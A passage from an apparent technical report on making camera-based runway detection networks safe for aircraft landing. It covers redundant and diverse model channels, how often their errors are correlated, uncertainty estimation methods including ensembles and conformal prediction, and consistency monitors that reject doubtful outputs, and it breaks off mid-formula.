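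Some checks need less hardware because they catch only some faults. Running the network twice on one chip needs no additional hardware and catches most transient calculation errors. However, it halves the rate at which the chip can process images, and it misses corrupted weights that produce the same wrong answer both times. Libano and colleagues triplicated only the most vulnerable layers of a small network on an FPGA. This added 8% more circuitry and masked 40% of the faults in a neutron-beam test.

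Another method checks the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's computation. If C = A × B, the column sums of C must equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. The computer appends a row of column sums to A before the multiplication and afterwards compares the corresponding row of C with the sums of C's other rows. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, this adds about 0.1% more multiplication, plus the additions. In a study of GPUs, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that such a method could correct more than 87% of the critical silent corruptions. In floating point, the check needs a tolerance for rounding, so it misses errors smaller than the tolerance. It also misses a weight that was already wrong when the multiplication began, because the sums are then consistent with the corrupted matrix.

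## Running different models in different channels

Voting cannot catch model errors if every channel runs a copy of the same network, so engineers who want voting to catch these errors have to run different models. The benefit depends on how often the models fail on the same image, which happens far more often than it would if their errors were independent.

### Identical copies and the loss of Ariane 501

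Suppose a network misplaces the runway on 1% of images. If three channels run copies of it on the same image, all three misplace the runway on the same 1%. The model error rate after the vote is still 1%, and the voter detects no disagreement in any of these cases.

Design guidance sometimes overlooks the errors that identical models share. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends running identical AI components and accepting a result only when they agree, partly to tolerate components with high uncertainty. One of its examples is Tesla's driving computer, which has two AI chips. Agreement between the chips is good evidence that neither has a hardware fault, but it doesn't show whether the model they both run is right.

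The classic case of identical units failing alike is the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software to measure its attitude and movement. One was active and the other was its backup. Both shut down within 37 seconds of main engine start, and the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded.

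According to BTW Media, the failure began when the software tried to convert a 64-bit value called horizontal bias into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The software came from Ariane 4, and the specification for the units did not include the trajectory of Ariane 5, which produced a value too large to fit. Each unit responded to the overflow by shutting down, about one data cycle apart. The Board traced this response to a habit of designing only for random hardware failures, for which switching to a spare makes sense. In this case, this response switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

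For a learned component, the equivalent of the new trajectory is an image outside the ODD or unlike the training data. The failure would be harder to notice because copies of a network would all deliver the same false position without any error signal, whereas the Ariane units reported an error.

### What can differ between channels

The remedy is to make the channels different. In conventional software, this is called N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) credits Chen and Avizienis with proposing it as a counterpart to redundant hardware. Aviation has used the idea for decades. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, in which two programs on different microprocessors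 controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold.

With learned components, developers can vary the network's architecture, its training data, the sensor or the whole method.

| What differs | Errors it may separate | What the channels still share |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Those caused by how one type of network processes an image | The camera and the gaps in the training images |
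| Training data | Those caused by one image source, such as a single flight simulator | The camera and any condition missing from every source |
| Sensor | Those caused by glare, fog or a dirty lens | The runway database and the aircraft's power supply |
| Method, such as conventional edge detection instead of a network | Those caused by training | The image, if both methods use the same camera |

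Giving the work to separate teams does not guarantee any of these differences. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) points out that independent development does not enforce different design choices, so the designs can still share failures. Two teams that work separately but both train a YOLO detector on LARD will build nearly the same model.

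### Why separately built versions fail together

Even teams that make their choices independently produce versions that fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why by considering the population of versions that developers might write for a given specification. The proportion of those versions that fail on an input x, written θ(x), measures how difficult that input is.

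If engineers pick two versions at random, each fails on x with probability θ(x). The picks are independent, so both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in service, gives

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If the channels failed independently, the result would be the squared mean alone. The variance added to it can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which is clearly not true of runway images.

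Suppose 3% of images are hard, perhaps because the sun is low over wet concrete. Each model fails on a third of the hard images and never on the others, so its overall error rate is 1%. Two models picked at random both fail on a ninth of the hard images, which is 0.33% of all images, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

On each image, a vote among three models fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, the same formula as for three hardware channels. This is 26% for the hard images, so the vote is wrong on 0.78% of all images. A single model is wrong on 1%, and the vote would be wrong on 0.03% if the models failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if failures were independent. Here it is about 23%.

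Voting can also raise the error rate. If 80% of the models are wrong on each of 1.25% of images, a single model is again wrong on 1% of images, but a vote among three is wrong on 1.12%. Adding more models raises the figure further, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on those images.

Eckhardt and Lee treat the system as failed whenever a majority of versions fail, even if their wrong outputs differ. This is somewhat pessimistic for runway coordinates, because if one model places the threshold too near and another too far, the middle value may still be right.

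Researchers often express the overlap as a correlation ρ between the errors of two models. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two models with the same error rate always fail together. If both have error rate p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For p = 1% and ρ = 0.3, both models are wrong in 0.01% + 0.3 × 0.99%, or about 0.31%, of cases. The second model is therefore wrong in 31% of the cases where the first is wrong. Comparing their outputs would expose at least 69% of the first model's errors, versus at least 99% if the two models' errors were independent.

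### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, which researchers had already debugged in an earlier experiment. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against those of another program they trusted.

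Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on only about 700 of the million inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed together. Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that if the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on only about 126 inputs. They rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

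About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is wrong at limited numerical precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Difficult parts of the problem explain these shared failures, as in the model of Eckhardt and Lee. A shared teacher does not explain them, because the versions that failed together often came from different universities.

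Diversity still helped in the same experiment. An average pair of versions failed together on about 13 of the million inputs. That is about 36 times the number expected if failures were independent, but less than 2% of an average version's failures, so comparing two versions would have caught about 98% of one version's errors. Knight and Leveson warned against concluding that N-version programming does not work. The experiment covered one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience.

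Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports two recent experiments. Ron and colleagues found that voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing programs from different models brought less than half the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and that the result depended mainly on the choice of models.

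### Measured overlap between neural networks

The most relevant measurements for a runway detector come from object detection. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator and counted, object by object, the errors the detectors shared. An error was a missed object or a detection of something that was not there. Their coverage metric is the average proportion of objects and detections that at least one detector gets right. This is an upper limit for any voting scheme, because voting cannot recover an answer that every detector got wrong.

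One detector had a coverage of 0.806. Adding a second with a different architecture raised it to 0.904, and five different detectors reached 0.956. The gain depended heavily on which detectors were paired. Assuming both detectors in a pair are equally accurate, the proportions of shared and total errors that Nagao and Machida report allow a rough estimate of the correlation between the detectors' errors.

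| Pair of detectors | Errors both make | Errors at least one makes | Chance that one is wrong when the other is | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 23.2% | 77% | 0.7 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 27.5% | 52% | 0.4 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 36% | 0.2 |

The correlation of 0.3 in the worked example is therefore realistic for two dissimilar detectors, while adding a second YOLO model to the first helps little. However, these detectors have high error rates and the images show simulated streets, so the correlation between two well-trained runway networks could be lower or higher.

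A practical vote also performs less well than the coverage suggests. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality from 0 to 1. The best single detector scored 0.588, and keeping detections that at least half of four detectors agreed on raised this to 0.609. Adding the fifth and weakest detector lowered the combined score to 0.559. All five were right on only 62.8% of objects and detections, so requiring unanimity would greatly reduce the function's availability.

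Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found the same effect of architecture in image classification. Two convolutional networks trained on the same photographs had strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of simpler networks and decision-tree models. The study used only 2,000 training images and did not try to optimise accuracy, so some of the independence may arise because weak models fail on many different images.

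More accurate models may fail less independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models agreed more often when both were wrong. A likely explanation, based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, is that better training removes errors on easy inputs first, so the remaining errors are concentrated on inputs that are hard for all models. This would be a problem for avionics, where only very accurate models are candidates.

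Studies have found that the errors of different language models are highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.83 across 105 pairs of models on numerical estimates, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, unlike the detectors of Nagao and Machida.

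Such overlap can make a vote useless. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Answering legal questions is very different from locating runway corners, and language models learn from much the same text. But runway networks from different developers could also share errors if they all train on the same open dataset.

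### Schemes that combine redundancy and diversity

Brando, Serra and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center have worked on adapting redundant channels to neural networks. In *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), they argue that neural networks conflict with existing safety standards because their behaviour depends on chance and on the training data, and that redundancy and diversity can help resolve this conflict.

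One of the group's proposals, *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Caro, Brando and colleagues), uses only a single network. The network runs two or three times on slightly different versions of the input, for instance with a little random noise added. The outputs no longer match bit for bit, so the system checks whether they mean the same thing, such as the same object in roughly the same place. The scheme is meant to catch both hardware faults and model errors. It should catch model errors when a little noise is enough to change the answer, but a network that confidently mistakes a taxiway for the runway will probably do so with or without the noise.

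*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) proposes another approach, which trains different models for different inputs. One network classifies a road sign, and a second estimates whether that classification is right. If the estimate is 0.9 or lower, the image goes to another classifier, trained only on images that the first check rejected. A third stage works the same way, and any image it rejects goes to a fallback.

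| Arrangement, on 12,630 test images | Right | Wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First classifier with its check | 52.7% | 5.6% | 41.7% |
| Three classifiers with checks | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Three classifiers, last one forced to answer | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

Wrong answers fell mostly because the system was allowed to reject inputs. The additional classifiers recovered 11.4 percentage points of right answers but added 2.3 points of wrong ones, so they improved availability and somewhat reduced integrity. The classifiers were deliberately small, and good networks get over 99% of this dataset right, so it is unclear how much the extra stages would help a strong model.

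### Different sensors and non-learned methods

If overlap comes from inputs that are hard for every version, the best partner for a camera network is one that finds different situations hard. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* both point to a theory by Littlewood and Miller, who extended the model of Eckhardt and Lee to versions from different development methods. Each method A and B then has its own difficulty, θA and θB, and the formula becomes

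P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be zero or negative. Low sun makes an image harder for every camera network but doesn't affect a satellite navigation receiver, and jamming affects the receiver but not the image. If a camera network and a receiver each fail 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, they fail together 0.01% of the time. Two camera networks with the same failure rate could match that only if all images were equally difficult.

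Safety engineers in the car industry use the same reasoning. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) recommends combining camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), because each has its own strengths and weaknesses. The paper argues from the physics of the sensors and does not measure how often they fail together.

One available test seems to contradict it. Nagao and Machida also ran a single detector on images from five cameras, mounted up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. All five together reached a coverage of 0.903, no better than two different detectors on one image. But the cameras were of the same type and recorded the same scene in the same light, so they shared nearly every source of difficulty. The scoring also put them at a disadvantage, because it used the objects as seen from the centre camera, and a nearby object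 appears in a different place from half a metre away. The result is a good reason not to expect much from a second identical camera, but it does not apply to radar or satellite navigation.

Li and colleagues provide the closest evidence on non-learned methods. They found that the errors of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, correlated only weakly to moderately with those of all the other image classifiers, although it learned from the same data. A conventional edge detector that looks for two long converging lines needs no training images, so gaps in a training set cannot affect it. However, it uses the same camera as the network, so fog defeats both.

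Vision-based landing has to work even when satellite navigation, the most independent check on the camera, is jammed. Inertial navigation still works then, but its error grows with time, so it can reveal a sudden jump in the visual position more easily than a steady bias. Engineers also have to keep the sources separate. A position that a Kalman filter has already merged with the camera's estimate is a poor check on the camera, and a wrong runway coordinate in the database causes errors in every method that uses it.

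Using different models also makes hardware faults harder to detect. Even with integer arithmetic, two different networks do not produce bit-identical outputs as copies can, so comparing them requires a wider threshold. That threshold can hide a fault that comparing copies would reveal.

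## Estimating how uncertain a model's output is

Comparing different models exposes an error only if the models disagree. An uncertainty estimate can give a warning even when there is only one model. The estimate may be an interval, a full distribution or a single number, such as a standard deviation of 2 pixels for a runway corner. A Kalman filter can then give an uncertain position less weight, and a monitor can reject it.

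Runway detectors produce a confidence score with each box, but this score estimates whether the box contains a runway, not how accurately its edges are placed. Engineers sometimes use the score as a measure of uncertainty. According to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, it often over- or understates the true uncertainty and has no statistical guarantee.

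### Noise in the data and gaps in the training

A corner estimate can be uncertain because the image does not contain enough information. From 6 kilometres away, the far end of a runway is only a few pixels wide, haze may blur its edge, and two people labelling the same image may mark the corner in slightly different places. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. More training images don't reduce it, although a better camera might.

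A corner estimate can also be uncertain because the training data was too limited. A snow-covered runway may be clear in the picture, but if no training image showed snow, nothing in the training determined where the network would place the corners. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and training on images with snow would reduce it.

Uncertainty from noise is easier to estimate than uncertainty from gaps in the training data. A network makes larger errors on hazy training images, and an algorithm can learn that pattern. If snow never appeared in training, there are no errors on snow to learn from. Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from such gaps, therefore rely on indirect signs, mainly disagreement between several networks that fit the same data.

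### A network that predicts its own variance

The cheapest way to estimate noise is to give the network extra outputs. For each image coordinate of a corner, it then produces a position μ and a standard deviation σ. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for a true position y is

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ + constant

The first term is large if σ is too small for the error, and the second grows with σ, so the network cannot lower the loss by always outputting a huge σ. If the error is 4 pixels, the loss without the constant is 8.0 for σ = 1, 1.9 for σ = 4 and 2.8 for σ = 16. The loss is lowest when σ equals the error. The network's error on a new image is unknown, so the best it can do is output the typical error on training images that look similar.

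A corner has two coordinates whose errors may be related, so σ² becomes a 2 × 2 covariance matrix Σ, which describes an ellipse around the estimated corner:

loss = ½ (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + ½ ln det Σ + constant

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, an Airbus-led team added such outputs to an already trained network that locates runway corners. They froze the original weights, so the predicted corner positions stayed exactly the same and the existing evidence about them remained valid. They used more than a million real images from day and night approaches to several airports. After training the new outputs, they rescaled the covariances to match the errors on a separate set of images. The additions raised the time per image from 20.7 to 23.9 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

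The corner covariances also determine how uncertain the aircraft's position is. To a first approximation,

Σ(position) ≈ (Jᵀ Σ(corners)⁻¹ J)⁻¹

where J gives the number of pixels by which each corner moves in the image when the aircraft moves one metre. If the software judges distance by runway width alone, J is a single number. For the 45-metre runway at 3 kilometres, the width in the image changes by about 0.0044 pixels per metre, so a standard deviation of 1 pixel in the width becomes 1/0.0044, or about 225 metres. At 1 kilometre, the same pixel error corresponds to only 25 metres.

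The Airbus team found that their position covariances matched the actual errors less well than their corner covariances did. They gave two reasons. Far from the runway, small pixel errors no longer have a proportional effect on position, so the approximation becomes inaccurate. The formula also treats the camera's lens data and mounting angle as exact.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, that developers train on the same images from different random starting weights. In flight, every network processes the same image. If network m gives the position μₘ and the variance σₘ², the combined estimate is

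μ = average of μₘ

σ² = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ)²

The average of the variances represents noise, and the spread of the positions represents epistemic uncertainty. If five networks place a corner at 501, 503, 502, 499 and 505 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 2, the combined position is 502. The variance from noise is 4 and the variance from the spread is also 4, so the combined standard deviation is √8, or about 2.8 pixels.

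The networks are expected to agree where the training images determine the answer and differ elsewhere. That difference is not guaranteed, because they share an architecture and a training set, and the errors of similar detectors overlap strongly. For example, if all five networks place the corner 20 pixels too far left, their disagreement is zero.

Five networks take five times the computation and memory of one, and five may not be enough. In *Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues trained networks on 12,000 simulated flights to predict temperatures and oxygen levels in aircraft fuel tanks. Accuracy stopped improving much after a few networks, but the share of true values inside the predicted intervals didn't level off until there were about 23. Their application runs on the ground, where the only drawback of using 23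 networks is that they are slow, but so many would probably need too much computation and memory to run on board an aircraft.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout obtains a similar spread from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, for instance 10%, so that the network does not depend on any particular unit. Developers normally turn it off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run each image through the network many times with different random selections, and combine the results with the ensemble formulas.

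The method needs only one set of weights but many passes through the network; Heidari and colleagues used 100. At 23.9 milliseconds each, 100 passes through the Airbus network would take 2.4 seconds, during which an aircraft on approach flies about 170 metres. Running 16 passes at a time on the same data-centre processor would cut this to a little over half a second. The random selections also make healthy redundant channels disagree, unless designers fix the same selections for every channel in advance.

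In the fuel-tank study, the intervals from dropout contained the true values at inconsistent rates, and the researchers considered the method of limited use. They rated the ensemble the most reliable of the three methods they tried, though it was occasionally overconfident.

### Calibration and sharpness

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if it matches how often errors occur. For example, 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals, and sharpness is how narrow the intervals are.

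Calibration alone does not make an estimate useful. Suppose 80% of images are clear and 20% are hazy. The corner error is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 pixel on clear images and between 0 and 20 pixels on hazy ones. The table compares two ways to produce 90% intervals.

| Images | Same interval for every image | Interval adapted to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | ±10 pixels, coverage 100% | ±0.9 pixels, coverage 90% |
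| Hazy | ±10 pixels, coverage 50% | ±18 pixels, coverage 90% |
| All | ±10 pixels, coverage 90% | ±4.3 pixels on average, coverage 90% |

Both methods are calibrated over all images, but the constant interval is useless for landing. At 20 pixels, it is wider than the whole runway appears from 3 kilometres. It is wrong half of the time in haze, and it gives the pilot or filter no way to tell a good image from a poor one.

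A good measure therefore has to reward calibration and sharpness together. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used the Winkler score, for which lower is better:

score = width of the interval + (2/α) × distance of the true value outside the interval

Here α is the intended miss rate, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval. In the example, the constant interval has an average score of 30 pixels, and the adapted interval averages about 9.

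Valentin and colleagues also judged their network for locating runway corners by calibration and sharpness. They reported well-calibrated estimates with sub-pixel precision, but the test runways had almost certainly appeared in the training data.

An uncertainty estimate can be well calibrated for typical errors but not for extreme ones. When the Airbus team tested their method on photographs of people, large errors were more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. For the larger of two versions of one network, actual coverage differed from the stated level by an average of 6 percentage points with a Gaussian, but only 0.2 points with Student's t distribution, which gives large errors more probability. A Gaussian fitted the errors on landing images much better, probably because runways vary less in shape than people's limbs and are less often hidden. However, these averages cover intervals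 from 1% to 99%, while an integrity requirement may concern errors that occur once in ten million cases. A test set of about 100,000 landing images is too small to show how common such errors are.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It puts a margin around the output of a finished model, and the size of that margin comes from a calibration set, which consists of examples with known answers that played no part in training. The procedure has four steps:

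1. Run the model on n calibration images and record the size of the error on each.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α and find the error with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the threshold q.
4. In flight, give the interval μ ± q for each new output μ.

The rank follows from a symmetry argument. Suppose the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, so that all n + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error then has the same chance of being the smallest, the largest or anything in between. Leaving ties aside, it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration error with probability k/(n + 1). The interval has to contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α, so

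k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α, which means k ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α)

The rank in step 3 is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.01, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the threshold is the 990th smallest error. The argument works for any model, because a poor model has large calibration errors and so gets a wide margin. The onboard computation is one addition and one subtraction per coordinate.

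The same formula limits how small the miss rate can be. A calibration set of n images has no error with a rank above n, so a finite threshold requires

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1

Conformal prediction needs at least 99 calibration images to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%, and 999,999,999 to guarantee a rate of at most one in a billion. With fewer images, the only interval that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide. Failure-free testing has the same problem, since it needs about three billion trials to support a rate of one in a billion.

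The calibration images must also be exchangeable with those in service, and many images of one runway are not exchangeable with images of a runway the system has never seen. Lawal and colleagues measured this effect by predicting how long simulated jet engines would last. When they calibrated on whole engines that the model had not trained on, 95% intervals covered 96% of the values for new engines. When they calibrated on a random sample of measurements from the training engines, coverage fell to 90% overall and 78% in the worst-covered range of remaining life, although the intervals looked better because they were narrower. For runway images, the equivalent precaution is to set aside whole airports for calibration. If a developer used one image from each of the 260 airports in LARD 2.0, the smallest possible miss rate would be 1/261, or about 0.4%.

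Even with exchangeable images, the guarantee is only an average over inputs. A 1% miss rate may come entirely from the 3% of images with low sun over wet concrete, and an aircraft approaching a runway in those conditions would then have a 33% chance of a miss. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so with one particular set of 999 images, the true miss rate may easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

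Developers can make the margin depend on the image by combining conformal prediction with predicted variances. They divide each calibration error by the predicted σ, find the threshold q among these ratios, and use μ ± qσ in flight. Hazy images then get wider intervals than clear ones. The guarantee still holds only on average, but if σ is informative, misses are less concentrated on difficult images.

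### Conformal boxes around runways

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* reports a test of conformal prediction on the first stage of vision-based landing, which is predicting a box that has to contain the whole runway. The researchers trained two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, on 11,546 rendered images from LARD. They ran the conformal experiments on part of a test set of 2,315 rendered and real images.

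They measured how far the true runway extended beyond each side of the predicted box, then enlarged new boxes either by a fixed number of pixels or in proportion to the box's size. They wanted 70% of the boxes to contain the whole runway, so they set the allowed miss rate, α, to 0.3. A box can fail on any of its four sides, so they allowed each side a miss rate of α/4, or 7.5%. This keeps the total miss rate within 30% even if no two sides fail on the same image.

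| Detector and margin | Boxes containing the whole runway | Average margin per side | Detection score before | Detection score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 0.8 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 0.8 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 1.3 | 55.8 |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 1.3 | 52.7 |

The detection score in the table is a version of mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, that counts a detection as correct only if the box contains the whole runway. By the ordinary version, which requires only sufficient overlap, the detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 before the boxes were enlarged. Nearly all of those boxes cut off part of the runway, since an error on any one side is enough to do so. The margins corrected most of these errors while lengthening the sides of the boxes by only about 11 to 16%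 and reducing the ordinary scores by only 0.7 to 4.2 points.

All four variants exceeded the 70% target. The researchers attribute this to dividing α among the sides, which is too cautious when one image fails on several sides at once. But a landing system could not tolerate a 30% miss rate, and much lower rates require far more data. With four sides, calibration requires at least 4/α − 1 images, so even all 2,315 test images could not support a miss rate below about 0.17%. The coverage also applies only to runways that the detector found, because a missed runway has no box to enlarge.

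### Intervals under unfamiliar conditions

The runway study used calibration and test images from the same dataset, so its results apply to familiar conditions. In an October 2026 preprint, Lawal and colleagues compared how 12 methods perform when conditions change, using seven engineering datasets on subjects such as the strength of concrete and the resistance of ship hulls. They tested each method under the training conditions, under a mild shift towards conditions that were rare in training, and under a strong shift. In five datasets, the strong shift meant values outside the training range, such as ship speeds higher than any in the training data. The table gives the average coverage of intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

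| Method | Training conditions | Mild shift | Worst subgroup under mild shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Conformal prediction with a constant margin | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Decision trees that predict their own variance | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |

Under the strong shift, the ensemble's intervals missed the true value 40% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage fell most where the model's errors had grown most. Improvements from choosing better settings on data from the training conditions had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under strong shift.

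The methods failed for different reasons. The conformal margin was constant, so it did not widen as the errors grew. The ensemble's intervals did widen where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 between width and error, but not enough. An ensemble may therefore still help a monitor pick out the more doubtful images, even if its standard deviations understate its errors.

Wider intervals were not always better. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. With one choice of settings, its intervals covered every value for ship engines under strong shift, but they were twice as wide as the entire range of possible values.

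One variant of conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. If there are too few of them, it returns an infinite interval, which means it has no usable estimate. Under strong distribution shift, it returned an infinite interval in 85% of cases, which was mostly the right response. On the concrete data, however, it returned finite intervals for 3% of the samples, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

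A change is hardest to notice when the inputs still look familiar. In one dataset, from a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian street, the winter readings stayed within their usual ranges, but their relation to the true carbon monoxide level changed. An ensemble trained on data up to the end of November gave 95% intervals that covered only 77 to 84% of the true values each month from December to March. The same kind of problem could occur if an airport moved its runway threshold. The new markings would look ordinary and the model could locate the runway corners correctly, but a database with the old coordinates would turn those corners into a wrong position, and the stated uncertainty would remain small.

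These experiments used small networks, tables of numbers and deliberately severe shifts, so the percentages do not apply to runway images. There is also evidence that an ensemble's uncertainty can be used to identify unfamiliar inputs. Heidari and colleagues left maintenance flights, which start with unusual oxygen levels in the tanks, out of the training data, and the ensemble's predicted standard deviation was clearly higher on those flights.

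The most direct evidence on vision-based landing comes from the Airbus team, who ran their network on an approach in fog at Charlotte, North Carolina. The training data did not cover fog. The network failed in several frames, and its covariances did not consistently increase in those frames. A Kalman filter that relied on them would give the wrong positions too much weight. The researchers concluded that, in addition to variance outputs, a landing system needs a way to recognise unfamiliar images or an integrity check on its navigation.

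## Using uncertainty and consistency checks to reject an output

A monitor is a runtime check that accepts or rejects an input or output of the learned component. It can miss an error by accepting a wrong output, which harms integrity, or make a false rejection by discarding a correct output, which reduces availability. Neither error rate is very informative without the other, because a monitor that rejects everything misses no errors and one that accepts everything makes no false rejections.

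### A limit on the stated uncertainty

The simplest monitor rejects a runway corner if the network's estimated standard deviation for its position is above a fixed limit, such as 3 pixels. This works as long as large errors come with large estimated uncertainties.

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* describes a test of such a limit on the Airbus team's networks for locating people's joints in photographs. The researchers chose the limit that best separated reliable points from unreliable ones. It kept 83 to 84% of the points and removed many knees and ankles that the network had placed on the wrong leg. On landing images, discarding uncertain corners brought the stated uncertainties of the remaining ones closer to their actual errors. However, discarding corners also leaves fewer for calculating position and attitude. The software needs at least three to find all six unknowns, and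 with exactly three it has no measurement left over for checking the result.

A network can signal that it may have confused one leg with the other, because the image offers two plausible places for the knee. A limit on the standard deviation fails when the network is wrong but the image looks unambiguous. The network computes the position and the standard deviation from the same image features. Sharp, well-lit edges had small errors in training, so the network learned to give them a small standard deviation. Suppose a taxiway crosses the runway and the network places the far end of the runway at the crossing. The edge there is sharp, so the network may give a standard deviation of 1 pixel although the error is 20 pixels. This is below the 3-pixel limit, so the monitor accepts the corner. Lowering the limit to 2 pixels would reject more hazy images but would still let this error through.

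The general reason, according to Valentin and colleagues, is that a network's stated uncertainties are calibrated only on images to which it generalises well. On other images it can be confident and badly wrong, as in the fog approach at Charlotte. To catch such errors, a monitor has to compare the output with something the network did not produce.

### A consistency check from satellite navigation

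Satellite navigation has a consistency check called Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM). A receiver measures its distance to several satellites and solves for its three position coordinates and its clock error. Four satellites are enough to solve for these four unknowns. With five or more, the receiver can also test whether all the distances fit a single position. If a satellite's clock has jumped, the measured distance to that satellite usually doesn't fit.

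Valentin and colleagues adapted RAIM to vision-based landing, with runway corners in place of satellites. The runway's dimensions are in the database, so only some arrangements of four image points can be a picture of it. The check has six steps:

1. The network predicts the image coordinates of the four corners and a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The software finds the pose, meaning the position and attitude of the aircraft, that fits these corners best. Corners with smaller standard deviations count for more.
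3. From that pose, it calculates where the four corners should appear in the image.
4. It subtracts these coordinates from the predicted ones. The eight differences are the residuals.
5. It divides each residual by the standard deviation of that coordinate, squares the result and adds up all eight.
6. It rejects the whole set of corners if the sum exceeds a threshold.

With rᵢ for the residuals and σᵢ for the standard deviations, the sum is

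s = Σᵢ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

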